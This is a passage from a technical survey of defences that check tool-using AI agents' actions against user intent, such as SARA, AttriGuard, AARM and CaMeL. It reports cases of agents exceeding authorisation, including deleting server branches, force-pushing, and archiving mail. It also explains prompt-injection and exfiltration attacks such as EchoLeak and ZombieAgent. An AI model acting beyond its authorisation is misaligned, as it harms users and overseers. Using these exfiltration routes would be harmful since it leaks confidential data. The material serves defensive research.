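More examples didn't always make the decisions easier. In banking, the share of runs that the patterns couldn't settle rose from 48% to 62% as the collection of examples grew, because legitimate and fraudulent payments follow the same steps. The assistant reads a file and sends money to the account named in it, whether the invoice is real or fake. Sequeira and colleagues intend the method for assistants with a specific purpose, such as a bank's, and exclude general ones such as Alexa.

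The main results for the four systems are as follows:

| System | Test suite and assistant's model | Attack success without and with the system | Ordinary work without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 47.7%, 2.1% | 69.1%, 73.2% of tasks completed |
| SIEVE | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.3%, 0.8% | 89.7%, 87.6% of tasks completed |
| Agent-Sentry | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 47.7%, 3.7% | 77.3%, 76.3% of tasks completed |
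| PlanGuard | InjecAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8%, 0% | false alarms in 1.5% of harmless cases |

PlanGuard's starting rate is high partly because Gong and Deng told the assistant to obey any command in a tool result, to test the defence rather than the model's resistance to attacks. The figures for Task Shield and SIEVE are for the strongest of several fixed attack wordings. Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew SIEVE's scoring rules, on a harder suite called AgentLure, and the attack success rate rose only from 5.9% to 7.5%. But this attacker could rewrite each attack only once, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 tries.

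### Vague requests

A record can keep attackers out and still not match what the user meant. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an assistant had exceeded its instructions. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models, the assistant did something the user hadn't authorised. In matched tasks, this happened more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

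Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases, adapted from the company's internal log of AI incidents, in which a vague request led an assistant to attempt something the user may not have authorised. In the first, a user asked a coding assistant to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, kept on the user's own machine or on a server shared with colleagues. The assistant listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In the second, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The assistant tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

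The four systems would struggle with either case. Deleting branches on the server clearly contributes to the goal of cleaning up old branches, so Task Shield would probably allow it. PlanGuard's planner and SIEVE's graph could include a deletion step, but neither could specify which branches to delete, because the user didn't. A model would have to decide which branches count as "old" from that word alone.

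Developers can settle some vague references in advance. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a hand-written directory that maps phrases such as "my manager" to email addresses. If a phrase has no entry and the request doesn't contain the address, the system blocks the call or asks the user. This works for people and places that come up often, but not for a word like "old", which means something different in every project.

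Under Anthropic's rule for its reviewer model, the user's message sets what is authorised, and anything the assistant chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone too far, the reviewer still let through 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent for the action. One user had said "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, and the model took this to permit a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server.

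### Questions

"Can we fix this?" could be a request for an opinion or a polite order. Anthropic's reviewer treats it as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix. Task Shield's extraction prompt instead tells the model to rewrite questions as instructions, so "Where is the dinner?" becomes "Find the location of the dinner". Without this step, the list of user goals would contain nothing to justify looking in the calendar. But a model following the same prompt could easily turn "Can we fix this?" into "Fix this", which would authorise changes the user had only asked about.

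A safer rewrite would be "find out whether we can fix this", which permits reading files and running searches, but no side effects. The same interpretation would have ruled out the new event in the Gemini calendar attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar error without an attacker. A user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the assistant archives and deletes some of them.

Grammar alone can't settle whether a question authorises an action. "Can you send this to Alice?" is nearly always a request to send it, and just answering "yes" wouldn't help the user. Unlike "can we fix this?", it names an action and a recipient.

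### Delegation

Sometimes the user hands over part of the decision. Jia and colleagues give the example of "complete my to-do list tasks", where the tool returns "Pay electricity bill" and "Buy groceries". Those tasks come from ambient context, but the user has asked the assistant to carry them out. If someone else can add a task to the list, that task contributes to the user's goal as much as the others do.

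An isolated plan would have the opposite problem of being too restrictive. The planner can't read the list, so it can't anticipate a payment, and PlanGuard would block payment of the electricity bill along with anything an attacker had added.

All 19 attacks that got past SIEVE on AgentLure exploited delegation. In each, the user had asked the assistant to carry out a task described in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced the description. In one case, the user asked the assistant to follow the action item in an event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had replaced it with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and the reviewer model approved the action. Liang and colleagues point out that even the user might not recognise the fake. Nothing in the run distinguishes the fake from the original, so a better model wouldn't solve the problem. The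 system would need outside evidence, such as an authenticated copy of the event.

Most delegation is narrower than this. "Pay the amount on this invoice" lets the file supply a number, while "do what this email asks" lets the email determine the action. *ToolFence* (2026) builds on the first kind by instructing its reviewer model that a value from a tool supports a call only if the user explicitly asked the assistant to get the value from that tool, or if the request determines the value in some other way. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) applies a similar principle to its task contract, in which retrieved information can fill in the details of a permission but can't create one. For an open request like the second, the assistant could first list what the email asks for and let the user choose, which would make the chosen actions explicit commands. This would interrupt the user once,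 and it would still fail if the user couldn't spot a fake request.

### Standing instructions and memory

A user may tell an assistant to copy the accountant on every invoice and expect it to remember. The assistant may store that instruction in the same memory as its notes from emails and web pages. If the check treats everything in memory as the user's wishes, it will also accept planted notes, such as the MemGhost one about a daily transfer limit. A record of intent therefore needs to include where each stored instruction came from, and a summary written by the assistant shouldn't count as something the user said.

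Even a permission the user wrote may be too broad. Claude Code users can set rules that always allow certain commands, and many had allowed every shell command to avoid repeated prompts. When such a user switches on auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in the user's place, Anthropic suspends the rules it knows would let the assistant run arbitrary code. Narrow rules, such as one allowing a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic also warns against treating a past approval as permission for later actions, which its reviewer did in some of the cases where it missed dangerous actions.

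Task Shield adds each new instruction to its list of goals, but its published algorithm has no step for removing a goal when the user changes their mind. If the user says "don't send it after all", the goal of sending Alice the report stays on the list, and the email could still score above zero unless the scoring model accounts for the later message. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) addresses this with a persistent record of the user's authority, which the system checks before each call that would change something. Developers have to write its rules, including the conditions under which each action is permitted.

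### Sub-agents

An assistant with a large job may hand parts of it to sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own prompts. The main agent writes each sub-agent's instructions, which appear where a user's message normally would. A check inside the sub-agent therefore treats every task as having the user's full authority, including tasks the main agent invented or picked up from a planted instruction.

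*Ajar* (2026) provides some evidence of how much it matters whether an instruction appears in the user's message. The researchers tested Claude Code's auto mode with instructions meant to make the assistant propose particular tool calls. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instructions were in the system prompt, but allowed every call tested when the same instructions were in the user's message. This is reasonable if a person wrote the message, but in a sub-agent another model writes it.

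Anthropic therefore runs a check when the main agent hands over a task, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It runs another when the sub-agent finishes, in case something the sub-agent read has misled it. This second check reviews everything the sub-agent did, but if it finds a problem it only attaches a warning to the results, which is too late to stop an email the sub-agent has already sent. Another option is to pass the user's original request down with the task, so that checks inside the sub-agent can compare each action with that request before the action runs.

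### Reading narrowly, asking, or agreeing a plan

When a request is vague, the system can choose the narrowest reasonable interpretation, ask the user what they meant, or show the user a plan and wait for approval.

An assistant can read a request narrowly without asking anyone, and this works well when the request contains a smaller, safer action. For "clean up old branches", the assistant could list the candidates, or delete only local branches that colleagues don't depend on. "Cancel my job" has no smaller version, because the assistant cancels either the right job or the wrong one. In general, the drawback of narrow readings is unfinished work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Intent Contracts* that a reviewer limited to the user's words couldn't check whether the assistant had chosen the right object, and that stricter review left more tasks incomplete.

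Asking the user gets the missing information from the only person who has it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, assistants that consulted the user before completing a task exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the assistants decided for themselves when to ask, and the more careful ones may have behaved better anyway. The simulated user was also always available and consistently refused actions outside the authorisation. Real users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and there may be nobody to ask if the assistant is working overnight.

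Approving a plan replaces many small interruptions with one decision, but the timing of the plan affects both its safety and how easily the user can judge it. A plan written before the assistant reads anything is safe from planted text, but it can be no more specific than "delete the old branches". A plan that names twelve branches is much easier to judge, but the assistant has to look at the repository first, and planted text could then add a thirteenth branch that the user would have to notice. Plans also fail when the work takes an unexpected turn. On AgentLure, IPIGuard, which keeps the assistant to a plan made in advance, had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested, at 2.8%. But the assistant completed only 42.5% of ordinary tasks with IPIGuard, compared with all of them when undefended.

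The best way to clarify a request depends on which part is vague. If the user has named the action but not the object, as in "cancel my job", one question giving the job's name and owner will usually settle which job they mean. For a batch of branch deletions, it is better to let the assistant search freely and then have the user approve the exact list. The approved names can go into the record as fixed values, so that code can block the deletion of any other branch.

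## What to check before a message is sent or a command runs

Once a system has a record of what the user authorised, it has to compare each proposed call with that record, checking what the call does, whom or what it affects, and where each of its values came from. The tool's name gives little of this information, because an assistant can use the same tool to send the quarterly report to Alice or to a stranger, and the same command to delete a temporary file or a year of accounts.

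*When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, published in August 2026, describes SARA, a system that is a useful model because it makes these comparisons separately. In the paper's example, a user wants an assistant to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice.

### Filling in a detail or enlarging the task

An assistant that ignored everything it read could never send Alice the report. The user gave neither the file's identifier nor Alice's address, so the assistant has to take both from tool results. SARA's designers therefore accept that ambient context will influence the assistant's calls, and they distinguish two kinds of influence. Runtime instantiation fills in a detail of a task the user has already authorised, such as the file's identifier. Authority expansion adds an operation, a recipient or an effect that the user never authorised, such as a copy to an outside address. If *O* is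 a tool result, *c* a proposed call and *U* the user's request, the principle is:

Induced(*c*, *O*) ⇏ Permitted_U(*c*)

In words, the fact that a tool result led the assistant to propose a call does not mean that the user permits it.

To tell the two apart, SARA first writes a task contract from the user's message alone. Each entry gives a kind of effect, an operation, the objects or people it may involve, and any values the user stated. For this request, one entry might permit emailing only the quarterly report, and only to Alice. The contract limits what the assistant may do without listing the calls in advance, so the assistant can find the report in whatever way works.

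SARA leaves tool results unchanged. A separate model, the Action Probe, reads each result without seeing the user's request and checks whether the text alone would prompt a tool call. If it would, SARA records the tool, the argument and the value. For example, SARA records an address as a proposed recipient if it appears in an instruction to forward the report there, but not if it only appears on a contact card. A colleague's legitimate instruction is recorded too, so an entry doesn't mean the text is malicious. SARA keeps the entry for the rest of the task, even if the assistant makes ten harmless searches before acting on the instruction.

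SARA also keeps a history of the allowed calls that succeeded, with their results. It uses this history to allow the file's identifier in the later email, because the identifier came from a search that served the task. It leaves out failed calls, blocked calls and claims in the assistant's own reasoning.

### Three conditions for a call

Once the Probe has flagged a result, every later call with a side effect needs a full review. SARA allows such a call only if it meets three conditions:

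Allow(*c*) = Goal(*c*) ∧ Chain(*c*) ∧ Arguments(*c*)

The goal condition requires the call's operation, target and scope to fall within the contract. The chain condition requires that the objects the call depends on came from earlier successful calls that served the task. The argument condition requires every value to have support for the role it plays in the call. SARA sorts the values into four classes, shown here with examples from the request about Alice:

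| Class | Basis for the value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User-bound | The user's message or the contract determines it | The name "Alice" in the contact search |
| History-bound | A successful call that served the task returned it | The address on Alice's contact card |
| Safe default | It is an ordinary setting that does not widen the task | A plain subject line |
| Unsupported | None of the above | The stranger's address |

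SARA blocks the call if even one value is unsupported. It then returns the reason to the assistant, which can look for another way to finish the task.

Suppose first that the report is clean. The file search returns its identifier, the contact search returns Alice's address, and the assistant proposes an email. The email would meet all three conditions because the contract permits sending that report to Alice, both values come from searches that served the task, and everything in the call has support.

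Now suppose the report contains the stranger's line. The Probe reads the search result and records the outside address as a proposed recipient. If the assistant then proposes a second email to that address, the call fails the goal condition because the contract names only Alice. If the assistant instead copies the stranger in on Alice's email, the operation, the attached file and the search it came from are all correct, so only a check on each value is sure to examine the extra address.

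That check needs one more rule, which SARA calls No-History-Promotion. If untrusted text first proposed a value as part of an action, the value gains no authority by appearing again later. Without this rule, the stranger's address could pass as history-bound because it came from a successful search. The assistant might also look the address up in the mailbox and find an old message containing it, which would give it a second apparently legitimate source. Under the rule, only the user's message or the contract can support the address, so the assistant could send the email if the user had typed the address.

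The rule doesn't help with the planted line that gives an attacker's address as Doctor John's. That line states a fact without urging any action, so the Probe could treat it as plain data, and the payment could then go to a history-bound address. SARA's designers exclude attacks that work only through false data. SARA also clears its records after each task, so if a planted note reaches the assistant's memory, the Probe has to flag it again when a later task retrieves it.

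### What the argument check adds

The designers removed SARA's parts one at a time and repeated their tests on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a suite whose shopping, programming and household tasks depend more on what the assistant finds along the way. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility |
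|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.79% | 72.5% | 16.07% | 65.0% |
| Full SARA | 0.06% | 66.7% | 0.17% | 56.0% |
| Without the record of proposed actions | 3.37% | 67.4% | 3.02% | 56.5% |
| Without the argument check | 2.49% | 69.2% | 2.73% | 59.1% |
| Without No-History-Promotion | 0.65% | 67.8% | 0.75% | 56.3% |
| Without the history of successful calls | 0.00% | 68.1% | 0.12% | 49.2% |

On AgentDojo, dropping the argument check raised the attack success rate from 0.06% to 2.49%, or from about 2 successes to about 88 in 3,528 attempts. In those extra cases, the goal and the chain had looked acceptable, and the fault was in a particular value. But the assistant completed two to three percentage points more of its ordinary tasks without the check. SARA also rejects legitimate calls that contain values whose authorisation is unclear.

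Removing the history did not let more attacks succeed, but it reduced the share of users' tasks that the assistant completed while under attack, from 63% to 53% on AgentDojo and from 55% to 42% on AgentDyn. Without a history, SARA has no basis for accepting a file identifier or order number that the user couldn't have known in advance.

All of these attacks used four fixed wordings, so the comparison doesn't show how SARA would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

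### Why the cause of a call does not settle permission

A different kind of check tests what made the assistant propose a call. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the run without the user's request and flags any call that still appears.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, reverse the experiment. They keep the user's request and weaken whatever in the tool results could direct the assistant. A model rewrites structured commands as ordinary sentences, and "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". The assistant then chooses its next step again from the rewritten results, with all its earlier steps held fixed so that the two runs don't drift apart. If *p*(*c*) is the probability of the call given the original results, and *p*₀(*c*) its probability when the results can inform the assistant but not direct it, the influence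 of the results on the call is:

CE(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

A large value means that the call depends on an instruction to make it. Commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a simpler test and blocks the call if the second run doesn't produce an equivalent one. If the second run uses the same tool with different inputs, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.

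AttriGuard resisted adaptive attacks much better than MELON. In tests by He and colleagues using Gemini 2.5 Flash, an automated attacker had up to 200 tries on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard and 82% against MELON. Raising the limit to 500 tries left AttriGuard's figure unchanged. The group was testing its own defence, so an independent repeat would make the result more convincing.

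Outside text can cause a call that the user has authorised, so even a perfect test of what caused a call would sometimes be wrong about whether the user permitted it. MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o. In all nine, the user had explicitly asked the assistant to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks rather than errors. They have a point about the risk, but a system that blocks these calls overrules a command the user gave.

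He and colleagues exclude tasks in which the user hands over the whole decision to text that an attacker could change. They keep tasks with partial delegation, such as a request to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page can legitimately determine which of them gets the email because the user has authorised both, but an email to Carol would go beyond the request, whatever the page contained.

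A user's request can also lead to a call the user never authorised. For example, an assistant told to email Mike might pick the wrong Mike. Because no planted text caused the mistake, the assistant may well repeat it when AttriGuard repeats the step. If it does, the two calls match and the email goes out. A legitimate call can also fail to recur. Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer ordinary travel tasks with AttriGuard because its choices varied between runs on tasks that needed up to 18 calls.

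What prompted an action is still good evidence for deciding which actions to check. SARA reviews an action more closely if a record shows that outside text proposed it, but that record neither permits nor forbids the action.

### When the same action needs different answers

A system has to know what a tool call would change before it can compare the call with the user's request. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) separates a call's output from its effect. An email tool may output only "success", while the effect is that another person now has the attached file. Some effects are reversible, such as moving a file to a recoverable bin. Others are irreversible, such as transferring money, and others cascade, setting off changes in connected systems.

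AARM is a specification for products that check assistants' actions, not a finished product with test results. Its main contribution here is a division of actions by how far context may change the decision:

- Forbidden actions stay blocked whatever the user or anyone else says. Deleting a company's live database is one example.
- Some actions are normally allowed, but the system blocks them when they don't fit the context. An email to an outsider straight after the assistant has read customers' personal data may be one of these.
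- Other actions are normally blocked, but the system allows them, or asks a person, when the context supports them. Deleting records is reasonable if the user has just asked the assistant to clear out their own test data.
- The system defers an action when the evidence is missing or contradictory. It holds the call until it has more information, as it might when an assistant tries to change a password outside the usual maintenance hours.

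Deferral suits a request like "cancel my job" when two jobs have similar names. The system could hold the cancellation while the assistant looks up who owns each job, which would often avoid interrupting the user.

Using context to allow a normally blocked action is riskier, because Errico's context includes tool outputs as well as the user's request. An attacker could plant a sentence in a tool output saying that the records are only test data, and the check could then allow the assistant to delete them. Context from outside sources should be able to make a check stricter, but only the user or the organisation should be able to make it more lenient.

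### Checking an email

An email tool typically takes a recipient, a subject, a body and perhaps attachments. All of these can be wrong independently of the others, and so can the decision to send anything at all. For "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice", the full comparison looks like this:

| Check | What to establish | Within the request | Reason to block or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Did the user ask to send, or only to find, draft or summarise? | The user said "send" | The user only asked what the report says |
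| Recipient | Is everyone who will receive it someone the user meant? | Alice alone | A hidden copy, a second Alice, or a mailing list |
| Provenance of the address | Who could have written the place it came from? | The user's own contacts | A line in the report or in an email |
| Content | Does the text disclose anything the task doesn't need? | A short covering note | Quotations from other emails |
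| Attachments | Is this the right file and version, and may every recipient see it? | The final quarterly report | A draft, or a hidden sheet of salaries |
| Timing | Do the user's conditions for sending hold now? | The user set none | The user said to wait for the board's approval |
| Number | How many messages does the request cover? | One | A repeat, or a rule that forwards all future mail |

The operation row should cover every tool that can deliver information to someone, whatever the tool is called. The Gemini attack used a calendar event to deliver information, and sharing a folder can disclose more than attaching a file.

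The recipient row covers cases where the contacts include two Alices and the assistant picks the wrong one, even though both addresses come from a good source. A planted address labelled "Alice" falls under the provenance row because it has the right name but comes from a bad source.

Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes software that connects an assistant to a mailbox, records where each address has appeared, and applies a fixed rule. The assistant can write to an address from a message's From, To, Cc or Reply-To line, but not to one that has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment, unless the user adds it to a settings file that the assistant can't change. The rule would stop the line in the quarterly report without relying on a model's judgement. On its own, though, it would let the assistant send the invoices to someone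 who emailed to ask for them, because the sender's address is in the From line and the rule doesn't check whether that person should receive the documents.

The correct recipient may still have no right to see the content. Alice might be entitled to see the published report but not the board's comments in its margins. A check can detect this only if it has a record of who may see each piece of data. That usually means labelling the data and keeping the labels when the assistant copies or summarises it. Tests of what caused an action don't check this. MELON, for example, compares two emails by their recipients and ignores their content.

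A check on how many messages an action will send has to include future ones. A single call can create an automatic forwarding rule that can send thousands of emails after the check is over.

### Checking a shell command

A shell command is a line of text that the operating system interprets. One line can start several programs, pass the output of one to another, and run a script that contains hundreds of commands, so the first word may describe only a small part of what happens.

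Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to "clear the build folder and run the tests". The build folder holds files that the computer generates from the source code. The assistant proposes one line that empties the folder and then runs the project's test script:

| Check | What to establish | Within the request | Reason to block or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain | What does every command on the line do? | One deletion and one test script | A further command at the end that uploads a file |
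| Scripts | What will the script do, including any program it starts? | It runs the project's tests | A stranger's code change has altered it |
| Target | Which files or machines will it affect once the shell has filled in every variable and wildcard? | This project's build folder | An empty variable turns the path into a parent folder |
| Reversibility | Could the user restore the earlier state? | The next build recreates the files | The folder holds the only copy of someone's results |
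| Destination of data | Who will be able to read the output? | The user, on screen | A public web page or an outside server |

When a user authorises an assistant to empty a folder and run the tests, the permission covers those two effects, not the text of the command. If someone else's code change has replaced the test script, the command will look the same but may do something the user didn't authorise. The check therefore has to cover the contents of the script and of any program it starts.

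No checker can work out in advance what every possible program will do. A script may, for example, download more code while it runs. When a command's effect is unclear, the system can defer it or run it without access to private files or the network. Confining the command reduces the damage it could do, even if the checker can't predict its effect accurately.

The target row covers what the shell will act on, which may differ from what the command appears to name. A shell replaces variables and wildcards before it runs a command, and a folder inside the project can be a link to one outside it. The check therefore needs the final list of paths, with variables, wildcards and links resolved.

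The harder a command is to undo, the more evidence a system should require that the user wants it run. Deleting files that the next build will recreate needs little more than a plausible connection to the request. Before deleting the only copy of a dataset, the system should confirm that the user named it or approved its deletion. A command that only reads files may need as much care as one that deletes them, because it can disclose information and a disclosure can't be undone.

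### Every route has to pass the check

Checks are useless if the assistant can achieve the same effect by another route. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* takes the principle of complete mediation from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle requires a system to check every access to every protected object. For an assistant, the routes to check include the email tool, the shell, the browser, scheduled jobs and any sub-agents. Otherwise, the assistant could use the shell to send mail to an address that the email tool blocks.

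Where developers install the check determines which actions it covers. Errico proposes four places: a gateway between the assistant and its tools, code inside the assistant's own software, the core of the operating system, and the assistant provider's service. A gateway can stop only the calls that pass through it, so it would miss a program that the assistant starts directly on the user's computer.

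The assistant must also be unable to pass the check on the user's behalf. Considus' mail software sends a message only if the assistant marks the call as confirmed, which it should do only after showing the user the recipient, subject and body. But an attacker who misled the assistant could get it to mark a message the user hasn't seen. The developer calls this requirement "a speed bump and not a wall". The rule about addresses is stronger because it runs in code that the model cannot change.

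Every call passes through SARA, but it falls short of the principle in one respect, because full review begins only after the Probe has flagged some text as prompting an action. If the Probe misses the stranger's line and flags nothing else, the email to the stranger isn't fully reviewed. Nor is an email to the wrong Mike if nothing the assistant read contained an instruction. Fully reviewing every call with a side effect, without waiting for the Probe, would close this gap, but it would require more model calls and probably cause more mistaken refusals.

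A restriction can also be set but have no effect when the command runs. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports on tests by Elad Meged of the security firm Novee on coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction the operator had configured when it ran a command. Google's advisory on the flaw carries the maximum severity score of 10.0. Novee works in automated security testing and has an interest in publicising such flaws, but Google's advisory and the bounties Anthropic paid Meged support the main findings.

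### What passed the check has to be what runs

A time-of-check to time-of-use gap is a common flaw in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses the changed version without checking again. Assistants create many opportunities for this flaw because a call can wait minutes or hours for a reviewer or the user.

The system should check final values, such as an exact email address and a particular version of a file, and the tool should use those values without looking anything up again. If the system approves sending "the quarterly report" to "Alice" and the email tool looks up both names again when it runs, someone could have replaced the file or edited the contact in the meantime. For a script, the system can compute a digital fingerprint of the file during the check and refuse to run it if the fingerprint has changed. Approving the current text isn't enough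 if the email links to a shared document instead of including a copy, because Alice will see whatever anyone adds to it later.

The same applies when the check itself changes a call. AARM allows a system to modify an action instead of blocking it, for example by removing a recipient. The system should compare the new call with the user's request again before running it. An email that now goes to one person may still begin "Dear both" or include an attachment meant for the removed recipient.

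Meged found a related gap between stages of an assistant's software. An early stage classes a command as read-only or a website as approved, and later stages rely on that judgement without checking whether it still holds. For example, an approved website may show text that an attacker wrote. He recommends checking again when a later stage uses the result, because the earlier approval was for a different use.

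### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Even a perfect check on single calls can miss harm that comes from several together. An employee's assistant may read customer records and may send email. If it reads the records and then emails them to an outsider, it has leaked them through two permitted actions. AARM therefore adds each action and its output to a running record of the session:

*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∪ {*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *δ*ₙ}

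Here *C*ₙ is the context after step *n*, *a*ₙ is the action, *o*ₙ is its output, and *δ*ₙ is the set of facts the system derives from them, such as that the output contained personal data. The system checks the next call against this whole record. One of Errico's example rules blocks any email to an outside address once the assistant has read personal data.

That rule would stop the leak, but it would also stop a support assistant from looking up a customer's order and replying to that customer, because the sequence of tools is the same in both cases. A more precise check would compare the data in the email with the recipient, and allow customers to receive their own details but nobody else's.

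The surrounding software's default behavior can also create danger. In Meged's attack on Anthropic's coding assistant, a stranger submits a proposed code change with what looks like a tidy bug report. The assistant reads the report, gets approval for shell commands taken from it, runs them and posts their output in the discussion. Anthropic's system disclosed secrets this way. It was reasonable to approve a command that only reads, and the assistant is meant to post results. Meged said of these two decisions, "Neither decision is wrong alone." Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, but in the final round he could still recover secrets without connecting to an attacker's server or changing any file.

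He found the problem in OpenAI's Codex CLI, in workflows whose stages share a folder. One stage could leave material there that a later stage accepted as trusted. If each stage passed on a record of intent and the source of each file, the later stage could treat the material as ambient context.

Small steps can also add up to an effect the user would have refused. An assistant might delete fifty files in fifty separate calls, or split a large payment into amounts that each fall below a limit. The check should also keep running totals for the task and compare them with the request.

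### Reading that sends data out

Many systems review calls that write, send or delete, but let searches and page visits through to save time. But visiting a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the address in that request can contain data. An assistant can therefore disclose data through an action that its designers class as reading.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could leak confidential data without a send action. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the account by Aim Security, the firm that discovered it. A stranger sends an employee an email with instructions that read like ordinary business correspondence. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about internal matters, and Copilot retrieves the email along with the relevant documents. It follows the instructions and includes in its answer an image whose web address contains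 confidential data. The employee's software loads the image automatically, without the employee clicking anything, and the request for the image delivers the data to the attacker.

The attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of websites the software could load images from. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before its public disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

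A check on Copilot's tool calls would have found only searches that the employee's question justified. The disclosure happened when the software displayed the answer, so the check must treat displaying an answer as an action whenever it sends a request to an outside server. The check can then apply the last row of the shell-command table to determine where the data is going. The simplest defence is to block outside images in an assistant's answers, since few questions about internal documents need them.

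Other defences also miss attacks that work through the assistant's reply. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had escaped MELON and found that 73% had reached their goal through the text of the reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON missed these because it compares only tool calls.

Some requests leave from the servers of the company that runs the assistant, and only that company can check them before they leave. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to search the inbox and visit a web address that contained the results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might see no trace of it.

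OpenAI responded to this kind of attack by letting ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as supplied, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. This stops the assistant from adding data to an address, but the security firm Radware then found a way around the rule and named it ZombieAgent. The attacker supplies a set of ready-made addresses, and the assistant spells out the stolen data one character at a time by choosing which ones to open. Since none of the addresses contains the stolen data and the assistant opens each one unchanged, every request complies with the rule.

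Choosing which of *k* addresses to visit can convey up to log₂ *k* bits of information, so a set of 32 can carry five bits per visit, enough for one letter of the alphabet. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025 and that Radware did not explain the fix.

Comparing each address with the supplied text could not have detected this attack, because the addresses matched. Two of the checks for an email would have given better evidence by showing that the addresses came from a stranger's message and that the assistant was opening one after another when the user had only asked it to read the mail. Opening a link from an email may be part of a task, but opening many links in a row that the user never mentioned needs a reason in the user's request.

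## Enforcing the checks with fixed rules and data tracking

SARA and most of the other checks described so far rely on a language model to judge whether a call fits the user's request. An attacker who can influence what that model reads may be able to mislead it. Some defences instead use ordinary code, which looks up where the data behind an action came from and who may see it, then applies a fixed rule. This allows much firmer guarantees, but somebody has to write the rules and label the data, and many harmless tasks break the rules.

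### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, passes data between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email could distort the summary, but it never reaches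 the privileged model, which is the one that can act. The privileged model may see an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can verify it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The user also still sees the summary, so an attacker could use planted text to try to persuade the user to paste scrambled private data into the attacker's website.

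In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw. Splitting the models protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and a line planted in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model then passes that address on without seeing it, and the document goes to the attacker.

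### A program that keeps track of its data

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to protect the values as well. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the Python language before the assistant has read anything else. For the quarterly report, the program might look like this:

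```
report = search_files("quarterly report")
contact = search_contacts("Alice")
send_email(recipient=contact.address, attachment=report)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value depends on. It tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these tags against a policy before every tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they only describe the data, and the policy determines what may happen to it.

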